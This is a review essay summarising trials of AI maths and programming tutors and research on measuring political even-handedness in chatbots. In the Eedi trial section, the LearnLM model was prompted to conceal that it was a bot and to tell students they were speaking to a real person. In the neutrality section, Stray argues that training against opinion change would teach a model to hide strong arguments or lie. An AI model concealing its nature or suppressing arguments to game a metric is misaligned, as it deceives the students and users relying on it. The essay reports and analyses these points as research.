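An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's work so far, start with as little help as possible and give more if the student still struggled. It could reveal the next step but never the full solution. Teachers at the school also supplied the correct answer to each problem and notes on likely mistakes. For a problem on finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, they instructed the tutor to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to watch for students who read the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

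The table shows the control classes' average scores, and for the chatbot classes the same averages adjusted by each chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control classes, which used a textbook, and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its guardrails prevented the harm to exam scores, which were almost the same as in the control classes. The margin of error is narrow enough that an average exam gain of more than about 0.08 SD is unlikely.

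The gap between practice and exam scores is a reason to be cautious about the tests on simulated students. Many of these tests count a tutor as successful when the student reaches the answer during the conversation, and GPT Tutor would have scored very well by that measure.

GPT Base could have harmed learning because students copied its answers without thinking, or because its mistakes misled them. GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only 51% of the time. If the mistakes were the cause, students should have done worst on exam questions that matched practice problems the chatbot tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this, and the most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", so copying is the likelier explanation.

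The experiment doesn't settle how much of GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base came from withholding answers, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes. Newer models seldom get school maths wrong, so repeating the experiment today would remove most of the mistakes, but a chatbot that is always right is also more tempting to copy from.

Asher and colleagues found a benefit and Bastani and colleagues did not, which two differences in design may explain. Bastani's Turkish control classes spent the whole practice period working on problems, whereas Asher's explanation groups read their feedback and moved on. GPT Tutor also waited for students to ask for help, while Asher's tutor responded to every mistake and so always had an attempt to work from.

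### A Socratic model with a human editor

The British trial that supplied Eedi's prompt template compared three kinds of help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15, at five secondary schools, who used Eedi's maths platform over seven weeks in 2025. Whenever a student got the first multiple-choice question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was always a pre-written hint about the misconception behind their answer. The other 74 got a live chat in which a human tutor either wrote the messages alone or checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. The platform picked one of these two options at random at the start of each chat.

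| Help after a mistake | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The middle column is weak evidence of learning, because the student has just discussed that question with a tutor and has only three options left. The last column is better evidence because it involves a new topic. LearnLM's lead there over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better. The advantage of live chat over hints on the first measure is much more certain, although the analysis may slightly exaggerate it. The analysis counted students who cancelled a chat before it began as having received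 a hint, so the hint figures may include a disproportionate number of impatient students.

Tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful in LearnLM's 3,617 messages, and they sent 74.4% of its drafts unchanged. The most common reason for changing a draft, in 44.3% of cases, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had found the answer. One tutor said it kept probing while the child insisted that they understood and asked to leave. Another draft asked a student to explain why option A was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with a one-line explanation. The trial therefore tested a Socratic model with a tutor who could stop the questions, and students might have done worse or left without one.

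During the consent process, the researchers told students that their tutors might rely on AI support. But the chat window looked the same in both kinds of session, so students couldn't tell whether LearnLM had drafted a particular message. Eedi prompted the model to hide that it was a bot, and the prompt's sample replies to rude students included a reminder that they were "speaking to a real person". A real person did approve each message, but a student who read that line would reasonably assume that the person had also written it. Because students didn't know which messages LearnLM had drafted, their opinions of AI couldn't affect one kind of session more than the other, which made the comparison cleaner. For the same reason, the results may not carry over to students who know they are talking to a machine.

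### Gains that may have little to do with asking

The most striking gains come from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared lessons from an AI tutor with the course's usual classes. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor in less time, KQED reports. The classes were a demanding comparison because students already worked on problems with their peers while the lecturer gave feedback. Miller told the Harvard Gazette, the university's own news site, that the course was already "very, very well taught" (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024).

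The AI tutor didn't withhold much. Its instructions were to keep replies to a few sentences, give away only one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Both groups spent their time solving problems, so the main difference may have been that students with the tutor could set their own pace and get immediate replies. The experiment is good evidence that a carefully designed tutor can teach new physics to able students, but it can't show whether the same tutor would have taught less if it had explained more. The Hechinger Report points out that the experiment also involved fewer than 200 undergraduates, all at Harvard. Kestin and colleagues recommend such tutors for students' first encounter with difficult material, which would free class time for advanced problems and group work.

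Two of the researchers behind the Turkish experiment, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, have since tried to improve on its result by changing what students practise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python programming course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which was prompted to avoid giving answers until they had shown substantial effort. Half of them worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

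The algorithm estimated how much each student knew at the start, how fast they were learning and how far they could get. It updated these estimates after each problem, using the number of serious attempts the student made and the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. For example, it treated repeated requests for the answer differently from questions about what a line of code did. The algorithm then simulated many possible series of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result and gave the student the first problem in that series.

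Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose problems were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher on average on a written exam without AI than those given a fixed series. Chung and colleagues say this may equal six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Students with the algorithm also practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others, so part of the gain may reflect more work. Newcomers to Python benefited most, and students with some experience did just as well with the fixed series. All the students had volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated.

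Everyone used the same chatbot that withheld answers, so the gain can't be due to withholding. The result does give developers a reason to put less effort into perfecting the tutor's questions and more into choosing a problem the student is ready for.

### How much help, and when

All these tutors faced Koedinger and Aleven's assistance dilemma, the problem of giving enough help but not too much. Holding back can help because people tend to remember what they have produced themselves, but it only works if they can produce it. The right amount of help varies from student to student and from step to step. When the fence tutor asked for the perimeter of the yard without a gate, the question was useful because the participant knew what a perimeter was, but it would have given somebody who didn't know a second problem to solve.

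Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made the best-known case for telling beginners more in a 2006 article, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. Their case depends on working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. Someone who knows algebra recognizes 3x + 5 = 17 and recalls the whole procedure as a single item. A beginner has to keep track of the equation, the goal, the rules for changing both sides and what they have tried. Searching for a solution this way takes up the capacity they need for learning, so they may reach x = 4 and remember little about how they got there. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark therefore recommend that beginners study full explanations and worked examples first, and that teachers withdraw this guidance as students learn more.

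Asher and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to a tutor that only asks questions. They warn that if its questions are badly judged, the tutor may replace one question that a student can't answer with a series of them.

Telling learners the solution can help them learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tested written help in four areas of maths with 274 participants. Those who got worked solutions from ChatGPT had average learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment had no Socratic group, so it did not test whether questions would have produced larger gains.

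Research on "productive failure" supports having students struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. *DIY productive failure* (2019) reports that this method improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course. The comparison group alternated between short explanations and practice, so the benefit didn't come merely from replacing a lecture with activity. But productive failure still includes an explanation after the attempt, so a tutor that never explained anything would be using only half of the method.

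Asher's experiment looks at first like evidence against Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's theory. The researchers excluded anyone who could solve the river problem, so the participants were beginners, yet they learned more from questions than from explanations. Those who did worst on the problem also reported the largest reduction in effort and emotional strain with the Socratic tutor, although the theory would predict that questions overload them.

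However, the Socratic tutor gave far more than minimal guidance. It broke the problem into parts, confirmed each correct step, could show a diagram and eventually gave the answer. Each part was small enough to fit in working memory, which is what Kirschner, Sweller and Clark want from a worked example. Most participants probably remembered enough school maths to answer the smaller questions. Asher and colleagues expect that people without that knowledge would learn little from any of the four kinds of feedback and would first need to be taught the basics.

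The two sides therefore disagree less about tutors than their slogans suggest. Both accept that beginners can't take in much at once, and both leave room for explanation. In practice they disagree about order, and the experiments tend to favour having learners make an attempt before they get any help, as England's product safety standards now call for. There is much less evidence about when a tutor should stop asking. Asher's tutor stopped after six replies, and LearnLM's editors stepped in when students became exasperated, but none of these studies compared a limit of six replies with a limit of two.

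### After the session ends

Most of these experiments tested students almost immediately. Asher's participants took their test within minutes, the Turkish students sat their exam in the same 90-minute session, and the analysis of Eedi's next-unit questions covered only those that students attempted on the same day. An advantage of 0.24 SD could disappear within a month. It could also grow, because the Socratic group recalled and used ideas more, and people tend to remember an idea longer after doing that than after reading about it. The Python exam came at the end of a five-month course, but both groups had a tutor that withheld answers, so it can't show whether the advantage of asking over telling lasts.

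The researchers also controlled when students used the tutors. Asher's participants were paid and had to go through the chat to reach the next problem. Eedi's chats opened automatically after a mistake, and staff in the Turkish classrooms kept students off other websites. A student doing homework alone can ignore a tutor or open a chatbot that gives the answer. In a two-year school trial of Khanmigo (described in the next section), most students made little use of it.

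Students who have a choice may not choose well, because they are poor judges of what helps them. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those who practised with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they hadn't. Such students have no reason to switch from the mode that gives answers to the one that asks questions, unless a teacher or the software requires it.

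Every question in these experiments also had a known answer. A student who learns to write 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 without help has gained some independence from the tutor, but the tests didn't measure whether students got better at noticing a tutor's mistakes, weighing an argument or reaching a view of their own. An experiment on a question without a known answer, such as whether voting should be compulsory, would have to score students on something other than their conclusion, such as whether they could state the opposing case in terms its supporters would accept or find the weakest argument on their own side.

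## Long trials and usage records from schools and universities

Over a school year, students often decide for themselves when to talk to an AI tutor, and they can easily ignore one that answers questions with more questions. Four large trials reported in 2026 followed students through ordinary classes for nine weeks to two years. Students whose instructors introduced AI finished about a third of a standard deviation ahead of the control group in one trial and about a third behind in another.

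### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. It offered hints and guiding questions but no answers. The other year groups continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software without a chatbot.

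Students given Khan Academy and Khanmigo learned slightly more maths, by an average of 0.06 SD a year (0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second). The effect on growth within each term, a preregistered measure, was barely statistically significant, and the first-year effect could easily be zero. An effect of 0.08 SD is medium by Kraft's benchmarks, and the tools cost only about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars.

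Khan Academy might have produced the whole gain without an AI tutor. In the second year, students practised for an average of 10.8 hours before their tests. Taryn Eames and colleagues had earlier estimated that an hour on Khan Academy without Khanmigo raises scores on the same test by about 0.0047 SD, or 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that use it most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours would raise scores by between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, and the measured effect was 0.084. The comparison is rough. These students were behind, and Eames and colleagues also found that weaker students gain less per hour, so Khanmigo may have contributed to a result this near the top of the range. The daily supervised sessions could explain it just as well.

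Khanmigo had few chances to contribute, according to the message logs of 563 students in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) sent it at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students did write after a mistake, a typical conversation contained three of their messages. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type, partly with the help of a language model:

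| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

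The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who typed "3x = 12" in reply to a question about 3x + 5 = 17 would fall into this group whether they had just worked out what went wrong or were guessing until Khanmigo accepted an answer. A Socratic tutor's questions call for short answers, so both kinds of student will give plenty of them.

Some students had an understandable reason to want the answer. In one conversation, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the student's identity, a student told Khanmigo to give them the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again. A student who cares only about the score gains nothing from revisiting a mistake.

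Oreopoulos and Low also found that, within the Khan Academy group, students who mastered more skills each week had larger gains. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better than others who had mastered the same number of skills. Khanmigo may still have helped, because it is meant to help students master skills, and comparing students with equal mastery could hide that benefit. Students also chose how much to chat, and those who asked for help may have been the ones who were struggling.

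### Sal Khan's reading, and a redesign

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, reads the results more favourably in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He thinks the most important figure is 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The 0.08 SD average includes students who had left the remedial sessions where Khan Academy was used, often because their maths had improved.

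Khan describes the 0.14 as the result for students who stayed in the sessions all year, but Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year effect by the share of the year that students spent in the sessions, which was about 60%. Directly comparing the students who stayed all year would have understated the program's effect, because the students who improved fastest were the most likely to leave. The division assumes that students gain nothing from the program once they leave, so if they do keep some benefit, 0.14 is too high.

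Khan is right that the control group matters. Most of the schools compared Khan Academy with other software, so the trial doesn't measure its benefit over having no software. But this argument concerns Khan Academy as a whole, and Khan agrees that students rarely used the AI tutor. Khan told Chalkbeat, an American education news site, that the trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters", and had previously told the site that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students.

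On 29 January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically soon after a page loaded, to make the tutor harder to overlook. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, whether or not they had made a mistake, or in how much they wrote once they started. Khan Academy then rebuilt its classroom product to make Khanmigo part of the practice itself, and Khan says all its partner school districts will use the new version this school year. The Tennessee trial ended before the rebuild, so it can't show whether the new version works better.

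A companion experiment in the same district tested a more proactive tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) describe NUMI, a maths practice program they built for research. More than 6,000 middle-school students used it for a single class period in March 2026 and took a short test without AI about a week later. Part of the experiment compared students who had an AI tutor with students who used the same program without one. The tutor avoided giving direct answers and, Chalkbeat reports, appeared without students asking for it. Students without the tutor could read a worked solution after a mistake. The Hechinger Report notes that a student can skim such a solution and move on without working out what went wrong.

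The other half concerned the rules for moving on. Some students had to watch at least a minute of a video and then answer three questions in a row correctly, while others could move on after attempting one question. The stricter rule gave students a reason to learn from the tutor, because help with one question would not get them through the next.

The tutor slowed students down. In the first exercise, those who had it finished about one fewer question and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each. They were also more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, especially when they needed three correct answers in a row. A week later, among students who had practised under that rule, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question that matched their first exercise. They did no better on the question from a topic they hadn't practised.

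The 3-point gain was only marginally significant and is based on one test question. Still, NUMI isolates the AI's contribution much better than the Khanmigo trial does, because both groups used the same program. The rule alone raised students' chances of getting three answers in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but it brought no clear gain on the later test. Students seem to have needed both a reason to work through their mistakes and some help doing so.

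### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four maths lessons each week. The others had ordinary lessons. The chosen classes were due to use the tutor for eight weeks between October and December 2025. Their teachers planned lessons around it, so students could hardly ignore it. Google also set up the student accounts so that Guided Learning was always on and students couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot, as they usually can.

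The teacher began each lesson by explaining its aims. Students then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. One typed, beginning with a prompt the teacher had written, while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. They swapped roles the next time. The teacher walked round to help pairs who were stuck, then led a class discussion and summed up the main points. Teachers in both groups had attended the same one-day training before they knew which classes would use Gemini.

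The Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and to score them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Students who were already good at maths gained the most. The estimated gain was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score. It was about 0.26 SD for a student with an average starting score, 0.45 for one who began an SD above average, and 0.06 for one who began an SD below. Google & Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and computer skills held weaker students back. Learning from written questions is harder for students who struggle to read. In Tennessee, where all the students were behind, Oreopoulos and Low found no such pattern,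 although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Conversations in which students mainly wanted the answer made up 5.0% of the total by volume. Another Gemini model made these classifications, so the figures depend on what it counted as a direct solution. A question can also give away the key step, as the fence tutor's did. Students may also have asked for answers less often because the teacher had written their first prompt and a classmate was sitting beside them.

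The trial is less informative about how keenly students used the tutor. Google & Fab AI report that 69.0% of students in the Guided Learning classes reached the planned 12 hours of use, and compare this with the roughly 5% who typically take up a new tool voluntarily. But the hours came mainly from attendance records, so a student who watched a partner type for 45 minutes would count as a user. Khanmigo's logs included students only if they sent a message.

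The trial also cannot separate Gemini's effect from that of the lessons built around it. The control classes had ordinary lessons, without the prepared questions, the paired work at a screen or the discussion of what Gemini had taught. Google & Fab AI say the teachers' part was as essential as Gemini's. Classes that did the same paired work with a textbook would have shown how much Gemini added. Novelty may also have helped, since the trial was short and teachers in focus groups reported that students rushed to class and pressed for more time with Gemini.

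### An assistant that few students opened

The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on each course's materials. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They paired instructors who taught the same or similar courses and gave the assistant to the classes of about half the instructors.

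When sections of the same course were compared, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower than those without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also scored 0.90 SD lower on participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

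In the trial described in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), instructors could choose between a default mode that gave direct answers and a tutor mode that guided students towards them. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor mode on, so the trial provides almost no evidence about tutors that withhold answers. For most students, the assistant worked much like an ordinary chatbot with access to the course materials.

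About 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11.3% involved practice or preparing for tests, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Asking for an explanation doesn't show that a student is avoiding work, and Liu and colleagues don't claim it does. But the assistant's default mode gave students little reason to ask for anything else.

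The survey suggests that the assistant replaced some contact with people. In classes that had it, users were more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions about the course and sent fewer messages. Little was lost if those questions were about deadlines, but questions about the material could have shown the instructor that the class was confused.

Bartanen, a professor of education, doubts that the assistant lowered grades. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so just once. Most of the use came from one or two science or technology courses, around exam time. Bartanen thinks an assistant used by so few students should have had almost no effect on the average grade, and finds a large negative effect hard to believe.

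If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their loss would have to be 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 SD. That would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, in many cases after a single session. Something else must explain most of the difference, if the difference is real. Students might have taken the assistant as a sign that AI was welcome and used ChatGPT more, which the trial's logs wouldn't record. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were only 30 instructors, and instructors decide how strictly to grade and how many quizzes to put online. Even with random assignment, a few unusual instructors can skew the result of a trial this small.

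The university hasn't treated the result as proof of harm or safety. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The wider launch is still on hold.

### Tools that instructors designed themselves

The most favourable result comes from a trial in which each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own class. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 42 instructors and 7,200 students, mostly in applied courses such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tool immediately or at least a term later, and gave instructors in both groups technical help.

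Li and colleagues measured learning by comparing each class's exam scores with those from earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor. If a class with the new tool improved from 70 marks to 75, while a similar class still waiting for the tool improved from 70 to 72, the estimated effect would be 3 marks. Across the trial, the estimated effect was 0.32 SD, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. Students took the exams in person under supervision, so they couldn't use AI to answer them. Li and colleagues added this requirement after the trial began, when they found that some courses' exams didn't meet it. The decision makes sense, but it removed ten sets of class results that the original plan would have included.

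Nineteen classes had coaching agents that used some form of Socratic questioning. But instructors built 33 types of tool in all, including practice tutors, guides to the course materials, and simulated clients for students to interview. The average class had tools for three different teaching purposes. The trial was too small to compare the tools, so Li and colleagues can't say whether Socratic designs caused any of the gain. They report that most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

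Students mentioned practice more often than questioning. Of the 1,414 who described what they valued, 49.2% mentioned practice or preparing for exams, and 14.5% mentioned saving time. Only 2.0% mentioned support for critical thinking, a group that included one student who liked getting hints before answers. Extra practice written by the person who sets the exam could raise scores on that exam without any Socratic questioning, though students may also benefit from questions without listing them as a favourite feature.

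The tools also look more popular in the survey than they do by other measures. Students who said the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1. But fewer than half of those invited responded, and scores in the universities' official course evaluations didn't rise. Attendance and other measures of participation didn't detectably change either.

Of the 25 instructors who introduced their tools during the trial, about half said that use was uneven or depended on the circumstances. One recalled that some students used the tool a lot and the rest only once. More than a third reported technical trouble. One instructor had rewritten the prompt several times, but the AI "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

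Giving a course its own AI tutor doesn't reliably help. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports that students with a tutor that drew on the materials of their introductory marketing course did no better than the control group in performance, interest or confidence. Students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less.

### Why the results differ

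The four large trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | What the AI did | How students came to use it | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Withheld answers | Optional, during compulsory practice | Remedial maths, usually with other software | +0.06 SD a year |
| Sierra Leone | Withheld answers | In lessons led by a teacher | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Maryland | Mostly gave answers | Optional | Classes without the assistant | −0.37 SD in matched sections |
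| 19 universities | Varied by class | Varied by class | Similar classes that had to wait | +0.32 SD |

The positive results may conflict less than they appear to, because a true effect of 0.1 SD would fit within the margin of error in Sierra Leone, at the 19 universities, and in the second year in Tennessee. The effect in Tennessee was also likely to look smaller because the test there was a broad standardised one, while half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics from the weeks of the trial and the university exams covered the courses themselves.

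Differences in what the control groups did probably explain some of the remaining variation in results. In most of the Tennessee schools, the control group used practice software other than Khan Academy, while in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini was compared with ordinary lessons. This fits the larger effect in Sierra Leone, but it can't explain the Maryland result, where students in the control group took the course as usual. The comparison is also between countries that differ in almost everything else. Within Tennessee, four of the schools used no software in their control sessions, too few for a reliable comparison with the others.

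The evidence that withholding answers caused the differences in results is weak. Khanmigo and Guided Learning both withheld answers, but Khanmigo seems to have added little to ordinary practice, while Guided Learning was part of a much larger gain. Maryland's assistant mostly gave answers, but too few students used it for this to have lowered grades so much. Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey is better evidence that an unrestricted chatbot can harm learning, because students there used it heavily. None of the long trials randomly assigned students to either a version of a tutor that asked questions or a version of the same tutor that gave answers.

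Teachers had a larger role in the more successful trials. They planned the lessons in Sierra Leone and designed the tools at the 19 universities, whereas most of Maryland's instructors left the assistant on its default setting. Another study by Jing Liu, described by Barshay, fits this pattern. It covered Goblins, a maths program with an AI tutor, in Deer Valley, Arizona, where teachers chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used the program less, though they may have been more motivated. Li and colleagues argue that the instructors' knowledge of their own students explains their result. This is plausible, but their trial did not include classes using a ready-made tool for comparison. A teacher's presence is also not enough, since students in Tennessee ignored Khanmigo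 in sessions that teachers or specialists supervised.

The best-supported explanation is that students have to use a tutor to learn from it. The logs in Tennessee and Maryland show that most students made little use of the AI, which limits how much it could have helped or harmed them. But raising use doesn't guarantee learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of a reading program by Carly Robinson and colleagues, in which children used the program more when human tutors encouraged them to, but didn't read any better. Opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically didn't even raise use. NUMI's tutor had its most promising result when it stepped in after a mistake and students then had to solve the next questions themselves.

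## Checking whether tutors treat contested questions fairly

Researchers check whether a chatbot or tutor is fair on contested questions by examining what it writes, because students' test scores can't measure this. They need a standard that people on both sides could accept. Viewpoint balance means presenting the main positions so that the people who hold them find the account fair. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, has proposed measuring it with a survey.

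### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, suggests taking several possible answers to a contested question and asking people on each side whether each answer fairly includes their view, even if they disagree with it or would have written it differently. Among the answers that the sides approve of equally, the AI should give the one with the highest approval. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views.

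Suppose a student asks whether voting should be compulsory, and a survey tests three answers. The percentages here are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who say it fairly includes their view | Opponents who say so |
|---|---|---|
| A: argues for compulsory voting and mentions one objection | 95% | 45% |
| B: says the question is complex and suggests asking a teacher | 40% | 40% |
| C: gives the best case for each side at similar length | 66% | 66% |

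If the two sides are the same size, A has the highest average approval, at 70%, so a company that only wanted to please its users would choose it. But A pleases supporters at the expense of opponents. B treats the sides equally, though both prefer C, the answer of maximum equal approval.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule formally. The rule first discards any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. The rule then picks the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. In the example, B is discarded, and C wins because its gap is 0 and A's is 50.

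Strict equality can lower overall approval. If the only choices were an answer with 61% approval from each side and one with 80% from supporters and 60% from opponents, the rule would require the first, even though supporters' approval would be 19 points lower and opponents' only one point higher. Stray and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because small changes in wording should produce answers in between.

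Stray argues that a simpler standard, under which a tutor must never change a student's mind about politics, would produce a dishonest tutor. A developer could measure people's opinions before and after a conversation and reward the model when they hadn't changed. But people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and this training would penalise both, so the model would learn to hide strong arguments or even to lie. Suppose a student opposes compulsory voting only because they think Australia sends people to prison for not turning up. Learning that the penalty is a small fine might change their mind, so the tutor would score better by not mentioning it. Stray doesn't count a change of opinion as evidence of bias until someone has looked at what caused it.

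### A survey of 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 American policy disputes, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected an ordinary answer to each from five models. They also instructed GPT-5.4 to answer each question three more times, once from each side's perspective and once with a short paragraph for each side followed by a sentence on the trade-offs. Each participant stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. A score of 0 means everyone strongly disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 1 means everyone strongly agreed.

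| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

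The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than three. Each side scored them only about 0.06 lower than answers that argued its own case. Both sides approved of Grok's ordinary answers almost equally, but not very strongly. On 19 issues, some other answer scored higher with one side and no lower with the other.

On a few issues, people minded balance much more. Conservatives' approval on abortion fell by 26% when the answer gave both sides instead of only their own. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". No fair account will satisfy someone who thinks that, so on some questions the highest approval that both sides would give equally may be low.

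The survey's main results measure approval, whereas Stray originally proposed measuring whether an answer fairly included people's views. Stray and colleagues also asked about fairness and inclusion, and the ratings rose and fell together. But people rated one-sided answers in their own favour about as fair as balanced ones, which is a good reason not to rely on one side's opinion. Approval is also weak evidence that an answer is complete. If opponents of compulsory voting have never heard the best argument for their own position, they won't notice that a tutor has left it out.

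### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

The companies that make the models have their own rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of the Model Spec's principles is named "Seek the truth together". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can override, so a tutor built on an OpenAI model won't necessarily be balanced.

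Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which calls for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The company wants answers that help people "reach their own conclusions". It rewards such answers in training and repeats the instruction in the system prompt of its public chatbot.

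Anthropic checks Claude's even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposing sides, a method it introduced in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One request might be for an essay in favour of compulsory voting and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model compares the two replies, and the pair scores badly if one side gets a long defence and the other gets a single sentence. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%.

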